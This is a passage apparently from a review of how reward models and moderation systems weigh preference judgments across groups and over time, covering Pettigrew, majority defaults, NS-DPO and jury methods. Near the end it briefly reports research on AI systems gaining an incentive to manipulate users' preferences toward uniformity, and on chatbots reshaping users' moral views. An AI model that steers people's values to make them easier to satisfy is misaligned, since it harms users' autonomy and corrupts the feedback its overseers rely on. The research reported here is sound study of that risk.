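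Parfit also considers the sceptical argument that we should give weight to other times because it seems arrogant to assume that one's present values happen to be the best justified. But if that is a reason to listen to one's past and future selves, it is equally a reason to listen to other people who are just as likely to be right. A developer who consults past decades out of humility about the present should therefore also consult people in other countries.

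Parfit argues that desires we have abandoned give us no reason to act. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper defends him against the charge that this view commits him to indifference about how events after death affect our desires, but ends by doubting Parfit's case for the view.

### Pettigrew on weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people choose by combining the values of all their selves. The value of an option a is

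V(a) = Σ_s P_a(s) · Σ_i α_{s,i} · U_{s,i}(s)

where P_a(s) is the probability that a leads to outcome s, U_{s,i}(s) is how much self i values that outcome, and α_{s,i} is the weight of self i. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about the book, describes a person as a collective of selves with different values. The formula has the same structure as an average over groups, with selves in place of groups and the same need for someone to set the weights.

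Much of the disagreement is about whether past selves should get any weight. The philosopher Richard Brandt, whom Pettigrew quotes, thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music before losing interest and turning to physics. She gave up time with friends to practise and study, and those sacrifices helped her win the university place she now wants to take up. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what her earlier selves were working for.

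He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to teach her and wanted her to go to university. If Roshni is almost undecided, it seems reasonable to let her grandmother's wishes decide the matter. Pettigrew believes that fulfilling the lasting wishes of the dead can benefit them, so the comparison is stronger for readers who agree.

Pettigrew argues only that some past selves may sometimes get some weight. Suppose Blandine now values physics at 10 and music at 2, while her past self valued music at 10 and physics at 1. If her past self has weight w, physics scores 10 − 9w and music scores 2 + 8w, so she should choose physics unless w is above about 0.47. Giving her past self a third of the weight, for example, would not change her choice.

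Pettigrew also discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. If Bill's values have changed and his past selves have no weight, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew suggests that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is interfering with the link between what he values and what he does. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a fatal accident on the way home, and asks for a priest before she dies. Her request reflects a real change in her values. Someone who recorded only the two requests couldn't tell these cases apart, which is the difficulty that Keswani and colleagues found with the kidney choices.

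Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's framework as a significant step forward but raise two objections. If people reset the weights at every decision, even sensible weights can produce inconsistent plans. Blandine might turn down the band this year because physics matters more, then drop out of her degree next year after giving her past self more weight. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights can be separated from values, since Bob's horror at becoming a conspiracy theorist may already include his view of how much his future happiness should count. Ratings could have the same problem, because a rater who objects to a comment partly because they think standards are slipping has already judged which period's standards are right.

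### From one person to successive populations

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended from one person's changing preferences to a society's. A forum could treat the raters of 2016 and 2026 as two selves and give each a weight. In the opening example, the forum would remove the comment if the 2026 raters had more than half the weight. But several of the arguments about selves don't apply to populations.

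A person who accepts a hardship at one time may benefit at another, which is partly why giving equal weight to all parts of a life seems prudent. Users who suffer abuse in 2026 because the forum follows the standards of 2016 get nothing in return from the people who set those standards, and many of these users may never have had a say. Balancing the interests of different people is a question of fairness, and an argument about what is prudent for one person doesn't settle it.

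Blandine's sacrifices have little parallel in rating data either. The strongest examples of past claims involve lasting projects that people worked for and wanted to succeed whatever happened later. Someone who rated a comment in 2016 was judging that comment, probably without any wish to govern the forum in 2026. A better parallel would be volunteers who built a community on the understanding that it would keep certain rules. They might have a claim that their successors should respect, but it would come from the agreement and their work, not from their ratings.

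Opinion in a population can also shift without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a fifth of the forum's users leave and new users replace them. If 20% of those who left and 80% of those who joined would call the comment harmful, while the rest stay evenly divided, the overall share rises from 44% to 56%:

2016: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44

2026: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56

The forum's judgments changed because new users replaced those of 2016, not because it recruited an unrepresentative set of raters. If the 2016 users had changed their minds, that would be a strong reason to use the later date, because the forum would otherwise hold them to a view they had rejected. Since they were replaced without anyone having learned better, the case for 2026 rests on the claim that current users should decide how their forum works.

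Pettigrew considers a version of this difference, in which Roshni's grandmother held her values until she died, while Blandine abandoned hers. He argues that this doesn't matter, because if a person is a series of selves, the earlier Blandine also held her values until she ceased to exist. His argument depends on a disputed view of what a person is. A forum doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it can ask living raters whether they still agree with their old answers but can't ask dead ones.

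The formula for selves also assumes that each self has one set of values. A population at any date includes people who disagree, so the forum has to choose group weights within each period as well as weights between periods. With three groups and ten years of data, that means up to 30 weights. Group sizes also change over those years, so a forum that weights groups by size has to decide whether to weight the 2016 judgments by the group sizes of 2016 or those of today.

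A forum can investigate why judgments have shifted by asking a fixed panel of raters about the same comments every year, while also recruiting new raters from its current users. Repeating some comments within the same session would show how much people's answers vary by chance. If the panel's answers change by more than that over the years, this would suggest that people are reconsidering, and the forum could ask them why. If the panel's answers stay the same but the new raters' answers differ, the forum is choosing between two groups of people who disagree.

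## Does defaulting to the majority restore the aggregation problem?

A forum that hasn't decided how much each group should count still has to choose a setting for its conditioned model, and the obvious default is the majority. Critics of pooled models object that those models side with the majority, so a forum that trains a conditioned model and then defaults to the majority may have the same problem.

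Restoring the aggregation problem could mean three things. The forum might get the same outputs as it would from a pooled model. It might hide the choice of weights again, so that users, and perhaps its own staff, don't know there was one. Or it might overrule the same people as before without having a reason to give them. One can happen without the others. For example, a forum that publishes and defends its weights hasn't hidden the choice, even if every output matches the pooled model's.

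### Two defaults that people call the majority

The forum could follow its largest group alone, or it could weight every group by its size. In the earlier example, groups A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users, and the model predicts that 35%, 60% and 90% of their members, respectively, would call a comment harmful. Following group A alone gives 0.35, and weighting by size gives 0.48. Both are below the 0.5 threshold, so the comment stays up either way.

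Now suppose that 45% of group A would call a comment harmful, with the other two groups as before. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.54, so the forum removes the comment, but using group A alone gives 0.45, so the forum keeps it. The group A members who would keep it are only 33% of all users. Following the largest group can therefore go against most of the forum's users.

This default also depends on how the forum draws its groups. If it split group A into three groups of 20% each, B would become the largest, and the original comment would come down at 0.60. Weighting by size is much easier to defend. It doesn't have this problem, because the three new groups would together add the same 0.21 to the total that group A does now. It also gives B and C some influence, whereas defaulting to the largest group gives them none even when they are unanimous.

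### When weighting by size reproduces the pooled model

Suppose the forum collects N judgments of a comment. N_g of them come from group g, and H_g of those are "harmful". The overall share of "harmful" judgments is

(Σ_g H_g) / N = Σ_g (N_g / N) · (H_g / N_g)

because N_g cancels on the right. Writing Y = 1 for "harmful" and Y = 0 for "not harmful", the same identity in terms of probabilities is

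E[Y | x] = Σ_g P(g | x) · E[Y | x, g]

The left-hand side is what a pooled model learns to predict. If the true share is p and the model predicts q, its expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. The right-hand side is the average of the conditioned model's predictions for the groups, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. If the ratings for the original comment come from the three groups in the proportions 60/30/10, both sides equal 0.48, so averaging the predictions this way discards the group information the forum recorded.

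The match depends on several conditions, one of which is that both models predict shares of individual labels. If the developer takes a majority vote among three raters before training, a comment that 30% of people would call harmful is labeled harmful only about 22% of the time, and the pooled model learns the lower figure.

The predictions for each group also have to be accurate. If the model's figure for group A is 0.04 too high, the total rises from 0.48 to 0.504 and the forum removes the comment. Real models have limited data, so a conditioned model and a standard classifier will disagree on some close cases. In a test by Gordon and colleagues, the conditioned model predicted the average score of ten raters better than a standard classifier did. They attribute this to how strongly each rater affects the average in such a small group. A forum that averages over all its users would probably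 gain less.

Finally, P(g | x) is the group's share of the ratings for that particular comment. The forum can replace it with a fixed share only if who rates a comment doesn't depend on what the comment says. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop this assumption for platforms such as LM Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. In their model each user has their own mix of tasks, so programmers mostly judge answers about programming. Suppose members of group C are keener to rate comments about their own group, and the ratings for this comment come 40% from A, 20% from B and 40% from C. The pooled model then predicts

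0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.62

and removes the comment, while fixed weights of 60/30/10 keep it up. Here the majority default serves group C worse than the pooled model did.

### Why averaged rewards give different outputs

The identity works because both sides average probabilities. A low-rank reward model that uses the average of its raters' weights averages rewards instead. If Δr_g is the lead that group g gives one response over another, and w_g is the group's weight, the two calculations are

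share who prefer the response = Σ_g w_g · σ(Δr_g)

prediction from averaged rewards = σ(Σ_g w_g · Δr_g)

They differ because σ flattens as the lead grows. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the response and a lead of 4 gives 98%, so a preference four times as strong adds only 25 percentage points.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show what this can do to summaries of different lengths:

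| Users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| One third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

A randomly chosen user has a 50.3% chance of preferring the medium summary to either of the others, so a pooled model ranks it first. Averaging the rewards puts it last, although both calculations weight everyone equally. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda count, which pooled training tends to follow, ranked the third of the four answers first, although Republicans, Democrats and people who were neither each ranked it second or third. Averaging the rewards favoured "not at all likely".

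Averaged probabilities may not match those of a pooled reward model either. Suppose half the raters prefer a to b and b to c, each by a lead of 2, while the other half are indifferent. Then 69% of choices favour a over b, and 69% favour b over c. The pooled model has only one set of scores, and if they fit those two figures, they imply that 83% favour a over c. The true figure is 74%, so the model can't fit all three.

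*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes that the rankings from standard methods often go against majority preferences. A chatbot developer who switches from a pooled reward model to a real majority rule may therefore change the chatbot's outputs.

Averaging rewards also requires the same person to repeat comparisons on the same task, which a pooled model doesn't need. Aiyer and Shao studied how many repeats each person must make before a ranking by average benefit becomes reliable. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average benefit between any two options. With the best methods, the number of repeats grows with log(1/Δ), so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles it. With a simpler method, which estimates each person's rewards within fixed limits and averages them, the number grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², or about a hundredfold for the same change. An early LM Arena dataset had fewer than three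 votes per user in total.

### Whether anyone can see the choice

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied the distinction between hateful and merely offensive posts in a dataset with three raters per post. It argues that averaging presents a value judgment as a fact, and suggests that models become overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. It extends this to reward models only as a hypothesis.

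A pooled model gives the forum a score of 0.48 without showing that the groups disagree or how much each one counted. In a conditioned model, the weights are a setting that someone can read, publish and challenge.

A default applies when nobody has chosen anything else. If a forum's operators install a developer's model and never open the settings, they know as little about its group weights as they would with a pooled model, and the forum's users know even less. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the jury composition they use and let the public try others. Operators who do this with their group weights have not hidden the choice, even if they keep the default.

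### The case for a majority default

Once members of group C can see the weights, they can ask why their group should lose. The forum's best answer is that it counted every user equally. Shirali and colleagues argue that giving people unequal weight requires a strong justification. A majority default also limits the designer's discretion, since an engineer who can set the weights freely can favour the group they agree with. The default is also predictable, because the rule stays the same across topics and users who know roughly what other users think can guess most decisions.

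Coyne describes majority rule as the default way of settling disagreements. Many people think it gives even the losing side a reason to comply, particularly when votes on many issues give the losers other chances to win. This helps less if the same people keep losing.

Suppose users split 60 to 40 on whether a chatbot should be direct, on whether it should be formal and on whether it should be detailed, and the model follows the majority each time. If a person's preference on one trait tells us nothing about the others, only about 6% of users are in the minority on all three, and most get what they want on at least two. But if the same 40% are in the minority each time, they get what they want on none. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns about users in this position.

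Even when losses are spread out, the majority's choices produce a chatbot that fully suits only about 22% of users, the share who are in the majority on all three traits. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on modelling individual raters, makes the similar point that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who doesn't correspond to any real one. For traits like these, personalisation is usually better than any majority rule.

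### Permanent minorities

Ben Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that counting people equally doesn't require majority rule. If five members of a group of nine always vote together, the other four have equal votes but no influence. Deciding by one randomly drawn vote would also treat all nine equally, and it would give the four a chance of determining the outcome.

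Saunders also imagines a society in which three quarters of people care only about economic efficiency and one quarter are willing to pay for beauty. Under majority rule, the larger group would win all four of four decisions such as whether to plant trees. Tossing a coin for each decision would give the smaller group two wins on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Saunders thinks a fair number would be closer to one.

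The forum's size weights can leave group C in the position of the four. Even if everyone in group C called the original comment harmful, the total would be

0.6 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.49

and the comment would stay up. B and C could together get a comment removed only if more than one in six members of group A agreed with them. If group A rarely objects to insults aimed at group C, the forum can truthfully tell group C that it counted everyone equally, but that gives them little reason to accept the result.

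Arash Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* concludes that real equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federalism, to protect persistent minorities. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of repeated votes in which each extra win matters less to people who already win often. In that model, total welfare is highest when small groups get more weight than their share of the population.

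However, a group that loses every time hasn't necessarily been treated unfairly. A forum can always overrule users who want to post threats, because it has a good reason that doesn't depend on how many of them there are. Group C has a stronger complaint because its members are the people the comments hurt.

### Unequal stakes

A majority with little at stake can impose a large loss on a minority, even if the members of each group change from one decision to the next. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election.

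They support this with a short theorem. Let d_i be how much better option x is than option y for person i, which is negative if y is better. Suppose everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote has a weight equal to the size of d_i. The votes for x minus the votes for y are then

Σ_i |d_i| · sign(d_i) = Σ_i d_i

so the option with the greater total benefit always wins. (In their version, benefits to worse-off people count for more.) Cycles like the Condorcet paradox can't arise, because the totals put all the options in a single order.

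In the forum example, 48% of users would call the comment harmful and 52% would not. If leaving it up harms each of the 48% just 9% more than removing it harms each of the others, removal does less total harm. A simple majority is a poor guide in such a close case unless the forum has grounds for thinking the stakes are equal for both groups.

Stakes are hard to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power, so the forum couldn't just ask users how upset they are. Angell and Huseby, who defend a different way of weighting votes, argue that the proposal faces serious objections. A forum that can't measure stakes well might reasonably keep equal votes for most comments and make exceptions where the difference in stakes is obvious, as when a comment gives someone's home address.

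### A majority of whom

The argument from equal votes applies only to people who have a vote. Coyne argues that raters have no authority over anyone merely because they are raters. They could gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. A majority of whoever signed up for a rating job doesn't meet that standard. Most of the raters behind Gordon and colleagues' standard classifier were White, so weighting groups by their share of the data would give White people a majority even on a forum where few users are White. The open-source reward models that Elle tested also matched some groups consistently better than others, so a deployer can't assume that an existing model represents a public majority.

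A forum that wants to justify its default by equal votes therefore has to weight each group by its share of the forum's users rather than its share of the data. If those shares differ, the outputs will not always match the pooled model's. Using the data's shares guarantees a match, but then the forum can appeal to equal votes only if its raters represent its users.

### What conditioning still adds

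Even when the outputs are identical, a conditioned model shows which groups a decision overrules, so the forum can measure how often each group loses. Over 1,000 disputed comments, it might find that its decisions went against most of group A 60 times, most of group B 250 times and most of group C 700 times. If group C's losses were mainly on comments about group C, the forum would have found a permanent minority and would need a better reason for overruling it than that it is outnumbered. Measuring this requires accurate predictions for each group and enough raters. As *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* acknowledges, a two-to-one split among three raters may only mean that one of them misread the post.

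If the forum decides that group C should count for more, it can change the weights without retraining the model, as Gupta and colleagues emphasise. For the original comment, moving t of the weight from group A to group C raises the total to

0.48 + t × (0.90 − 0.35)

which passes 0.5 once t is above about 0.036. A shift of four percentage points would therefore remove the comment, and the forum could check which past decisions the same shift would reverse. It could also change the aggregation rule itself. Freedman designed the aggregation step as a separate component for this reason. With a pooled model that has no record of who gave each judgment, the forum would have to collect new ratings and train again.

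Changing the weights is this easy only when the system uses the reward model directly, to moderate comments or to choose among a chatbot's draft responses. If a developer has already trained a chatbot on the scores, the old weights have shaped its behaviour. The developer doesn't have to retrain the reward model, but must retrain the chatbot with the new weights before group C's judgments have more effect on what it writes.

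## Does defaulting to the latest period restore the aggregation problem?

A forum that retrains its model every month on the newest ratings has chosen the present as its reference date, probably without discussing it. This default can restore the aggregation problem in the same ways that following the majority can, by reproducing a pooled model's outputs, hiding a choice, or overruling people without a reason to give them. It seems more innocent because nobody expects moderators to enforce the standards of ten years ago. But choosing a date can only settle disagreements between periods, such as 2016 and 2026, and not between two people who rated the same comment last week.

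### How NS-DPO favours recent judgments

NS-DPO, the method that Son and colleagues developed, is the most explicit version of this default. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Each judgment i has a time stamp t_i, and the current time is T. Training minimises

Σ_i γ^(T − t_i − 1) · L_i

where L_i is the usual loss on judgment i and γ is a number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, all judgments count equally. With γ = 0.95, a value used in several of the experiments, a judgment loses half its weight in about 14 steps. Over 100 steps with equal amounts of data, the last 14 steps get 52% of the total weight.

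Son and colleagues want to learn the reward function at time T, and they say they treat present preferences as "the most important". They also point out that the model stays fixed after training, so future users will get a model that follows earlier preferences.

Once the present is the target, choosing γ becomes a technical problem. The paper's main theorem uses

γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

where B is an upper limit on how far preferences drift in total over T steps, and d is the number of parameters in a simplified model. If d = 8, T = 100 and B = 2, then γ = 0.95. If B = 8, then γ = 0.90, and a judgment's weight halves in under seven steps. But the theorem measures a model's error by the preferences of time T, so it can't show that T is the right time to use. Son and colleagues mention that the method could aim at another date by discounting judgments according to their distance from it in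 either direction. A forum could use this version to reproduce the standards of 2016.

Accuracy also doesn't narrow the choice of γ much. In a simulation with known drift, NS-DPO predicted over 80% of choices correctly with γ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97. A judgment's weight halves in one step at 0.5 and in about 23 steps at 0.97.

The formula also has no term for who gave a judgment. If two people disagree at step 100, both judgments get a weight of 1, and the model must learn a single score from them. NS-DPO therefore pools people's judgments within a period just as ordinary training does.

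### A country in place of a date

To test the method, Son and colleagues created data in which opinion shifted in a known way, using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The first 33 of 100 time steps used American opinions, the last 33 used those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the steps in between blended the two. They kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. They then tested a Llama 2 model on new questions, taking the second country's preferences as correct.

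NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of these preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that don't account for time. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped, perhaps because the test date, step 101, never appeared in training.

The method came to favour Brazilian opinions over American ones because the Brazilian opinions had later time stamps, not because anyone in the dataset changed their mind. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm can follow a shift, and Son and colleagues list changes in who answers among the causes of drift. But it lets a date stand in for a population, as it did with the Canadian and Irish raters.

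If a company moved its rating work from the United States to Brazil to save money, the same formula would discount American opinions as if they were out of date. With γ = 0.95 and equal data at each step, the first 33 steps, which are entirely American, get only 2.6% of the total weight. A developer who proposed 2.6% as the Americans' group weight would have to defend it, but a developer who sets γ can get the same result and describe it as keeping the model current.

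### Juries from three centuries

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment keeps a separate set of weights for each rater, so we can fix the period and see which choices remain. In the demonstration, juries of simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries vote on ten possible answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft.

Freedman specified each century's values by hand, as weights on six moral concerns that include care, equality and respect for authority. The 16th-century population is 75% traditionalist and 25% reformist, the 20th is evenly split between traditionalists and liberals, and the 21st is 70% progressive and 30% conservative. For each question, Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 people from each century, and another 200 with equal numbers from all three. Freedman then picked winners using four voting rules: plurality, which counts first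 choices; instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest answers in rounds; the Borda count; and the Copeland rule.

The four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in 7 of the 9 single-century cases, but in only 1 of the 3 mixed ones. This seems to favour choosing one period, because the result then depends less on how the forum counts votes. However, both single-century exceptions involved 21st-century juries, which a latest-period default would use. On witchcraft, plurality and instant-runoff voting favoured an answer based on due process and freedom of conscience, while Borda and Copeland favoured one about superstition killing innocent people. Both answers oppose punishment, so the voting rule changed the reasoning but not the verdict.

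Disagreement among jurors doesn't fully explain the pattern. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost as unrelated as the mixed juries' rankings, with both average correlations below 0.1, yet the four rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century jurors.

Jurors can also disagree when the voting rules all pick the same answer. On women's rights, all four rules picked the same winner for the 21st-century juries, an answer that women should unconditionally have the same rights as men. Under Freedman's published weights, a typical conservative juror would rank this answer last of the ten. The good reasons to overrule that juror are arguments for equal rights and have nothing to do with the date.

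The demonstration shows that a jury from a single period still needs a rule for settling its disagreements. It uses three questions and invented values, so it can't show how often a voting rule would matter for real people.

### How many years a jury should cover

A forum that recruits new raters every year has to decide how long to keep the old ones. Freedman proposes a sliding-window jury, which consists of everyone recruited in the last ω periods, and proves a limit on how far it can be from the current population:

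distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

Here each person's values are represented as a direction in space. The distance between the jury and the population is how far, on average, the jurors' directions would have to move to match the population's, and δ is the furthest the population can move in one period. Estimation error comes from mistakes in fitting each juror's weights, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors.

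The last term measures staleness. Jurors who joined j periods ago come from a population that is at most jδ away from today's. The average of these bounds, 0, δ, 2δ, …, (ω − 1)δ, is (ω − 1)δ/2.

If δ is 0.02 a year, a five-year window adds a staleness error of at most 0.04, and an 11-year window at most 0.10. But a longer window also includes more jurors, which reduces the sampling error. Suppose the forum recruits 30 people a year and the sampling error for a window of ω years is (30ω)^(−1/5), which is close to the rate that Freedman expects with six moral concerns. The sampling error plus the maximum staleness error is then smallest with a seven-year window, or with a four-year window if opinion can move twice as fast.

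These calculations all measure error relative to today's population. A forum might prefer to follow the average opinion of the last ten years, so that its rules don't depend on opinion in a single year. A ten-year window would then have no staleness error, while a one-year window could be off by as much as 4.5δ. As with γ, someone has to choose the present as the target before the best window length becomes a technical question.

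Freedman's model also, by design, does not distinguish between people changing their minds and new people replacing them. This makes the bound widely applicable, but the difference affects why a forum should follow the later judgments.

### Two dates for one comment

Even a forum that has chosen the present must decide what the choice applies to. In the original example, groups A, B and C made up 60%, 30% and 10% of users, the total was 0.48 and the comment stayed up. If the shares change to 50%, 35% and 15%, the total becomes

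0.50 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.52

and the forum removes the comment, although no group has changed its view. The judgments and the population shares each need a date.

These dates can easily differ in practice, because a forum can update its user statistics every day, while new ratings cost money. Imagine that group A has also become more tolerant, so that only 30% of its members would now call the comment harmful. There are four possible totals:

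| | Old shares (60/30/10) | New shares (50/35/15) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judgments | 0.48, keep | 0.52, remove |
| New judgments | 0.45, keep | 0.495, keep |

The comment stays up if the forum uses ratings and user statistics from the same period, old or new. If it combines old ratings with new user statistics, it removes the comment, even though most users in each period would not have called it harmful.

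A pooled model trained only on the latest ratings takes both from the same period. For a comment x and the current period T, it learns to predict the same sum as any other pooled model, with a date added:

Σ_g P(g | x, T) · E[Y | x, g, T]

The shares P(g | x, T) reflect who has recently rated comments like x, and these people may not represent the forum's users. So if the forum conditions on the latest period but not on raters or groups, it replaces one pooled model with a more recent pooled model.

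### The case for following the present

The best reason to use current opinion is that the decisions affect people who are alive now. If earlier periods also vote, people who will never live with a result can decide it. In Freedman's mixed juries, for example, plurality and instant-runoff voting on women's rights most often chose an answer that would deny women the vote because heaven had set men above them. The 16th-century juries had picked this answer in all 200 draws, while the 20th- and 21st-century juries favoured two different answers.

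But this argument supports asking living people, not giving judgments less weight just because they are old. Someone who rated comments in 2016 and still uses the forum is affected as much as any newcomer. Under NS-DPO with γ = 0.95, the weight of that person's judgment would fall to a quarter of its original value in 27 steps, even if their view hadn't changed. A forum that wants to follow its current users can ask its earlier raters again and give their new answers full weight.

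Later judgments may also rest on better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses methods that try to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more. These methods can correct for preferences based on a false rumour, but the paper points out that they don't settle what to do when a well-informed person's values change.

Freedman's main argument is that a fixed date would lock in old values. Suppose the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, a founding event of the field, had built AI with their own values and the world had used it as widely as we use chatbots today. Freedman argues that people would now regard its values as repressive, and that its continued use would have held back moral change. The cost of retraining makes lock-in more likely because it gives developers a reason to put off updates.

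This is a strong argument for updating a model, but a much weaker one for using only the latest period, because a ten-year window also moves forward, though more slowly.

### Passing shocks

Recent judgments may reflect a temporary mood. Suppose 46% of users normally call a certain kind of comment harmful, but the figure rises to 70% for two weeks after a widely reported attack. A model trained on those two weeks predicts 0.70, and one trained on the last 52 weeks predicts about 0.47. If the forum uses a long history of ratings and discounts them by a factor of γ per week, the prediction is about 0.48 with γ = 0.95 and about 0.58 with γ = 0.7. Whether the comment stays up therefore depends on γ, and both values are in the range that worked well in Son and colleagues' simulation.

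A longer memory isn't always better, because the attack may have alerted users to a danger they had overlooked, in which case the forum should respond at once. The ratings from those two weeks look the same whether or not this happened, much as the kidney choices that Keswani and colleagues collected could result from either fatigue or reflection.

The theorem for γ doesn't help with this problem, because the drift limit B adds up every movement of opinion, whatever its direction. A jump that later reverses therefore counts twice. A larger B means a lower γ, so a history of passing shocks leads the forum to give more weight to the latest judgments, which makes it more sensitive to the next shock.

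A single rating can also be premature. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that raters usually judge a response when they read it, before they can see what happens if someone acts on it. A user may like a chatbot's advice to confront their manager and a month later regret having followed it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that following a snapshot of people's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A forum that replaces its ratings every month would miss regrets that take longer to appear, unless it also asked people about old decisions.

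The raters' working conditions might also affect their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally. The paper sets out ways to test this hypothesis. If it is right, ratings from a month in which raters saw a lot of disturbing material could look like a change in public taste.

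### Judgments that the system has influenced

The newest ratings may come from people who have used the system for years. If the system has influenced their opinions, a model trained on those ratings is partly learning from the earlier system.

A model's suggestions can influence raters immediately. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw a language model's suggested labels. They often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models also scored higher when they were evaluated against these labels. If a forum shows raters its model's prediction, the model's measured accuracy could therefore rise because the raters moved towards the model.

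Conversations with chatbots can also affect people for weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. People's judgments moved towards the principles of the chatbot they talked to. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based judgment and 0.98 in consequence-based judgment. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the arguments about those cases without changing their general outlook.

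A smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot could make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient. Its 53 participants rated wrongdoing on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 two weeks later.

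These changes are hard to interpret because the chatbot always argued for higher ratings when the first rating was low and for lower ones when it was high, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second attempt anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. In both this study and the one by Lyu and colleagues, the chatbots were told to promote a view, so an ordinary chatbot may have less influence.

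In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model what happens when this influence feeds back into training. A group of users and an AI system try to estimate an unknown number. The system learns from the users' beliefs, and the users treat its answer as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ how much the system trusts each user, and λ₂ how much each user trusts the system. The group fails to converge on the truth if

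(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. The theorem concerns questions with a true answer, so it doesn't apply directly to whether a joke is offensive. But people could become overconfident about values in the same way if they heard their own opinions repeated as though they were somebody else's.

The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT and found that after three switches to a newer version, the trend in the diversity of users' messages about morality, politics and religion turned downward. Over the whole period, though, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and can't yet explain the drops.

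A system can also change its ratings without persuading anyone, by changing who uses it. If half of group C leaves the forum because it keeps hurtful comments up, then of every 95 remaining users, 60 are from group A, 30 from B and 5 from C. The share who would call the original comment harmful falls from 0.48 to 0.46. The latest ratings then seem to support the forum's decision more strongly, because some of the people hurt by that decision have left.

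In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one copy with an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other with an audience that was 90% Republican. For three types of model, the copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagreed. The contrast was deliberately extreme, so commercial chatbots may differ much less.

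In a smaller test, Törnberg and colleagues found that giving both copies feedback from the whole population reduced the difference from 31.9% to 3.8% of questions. But they note that this leaves open whose preferences should define the shared target.

Following the latest preferences may even reward a system for changing them. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) warns that a less diverse set of preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI system an incentive to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues identified the same kind of incentive when there is only one user.

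### When retraining recovers people's own opinions

Feedback from a system into later ratings doesn't always entrench its mistakes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models that developers repeatedly retrain on data the models have influenced. In the simplest version, each new model is

f(t+1) = α · f* + β · f(t)

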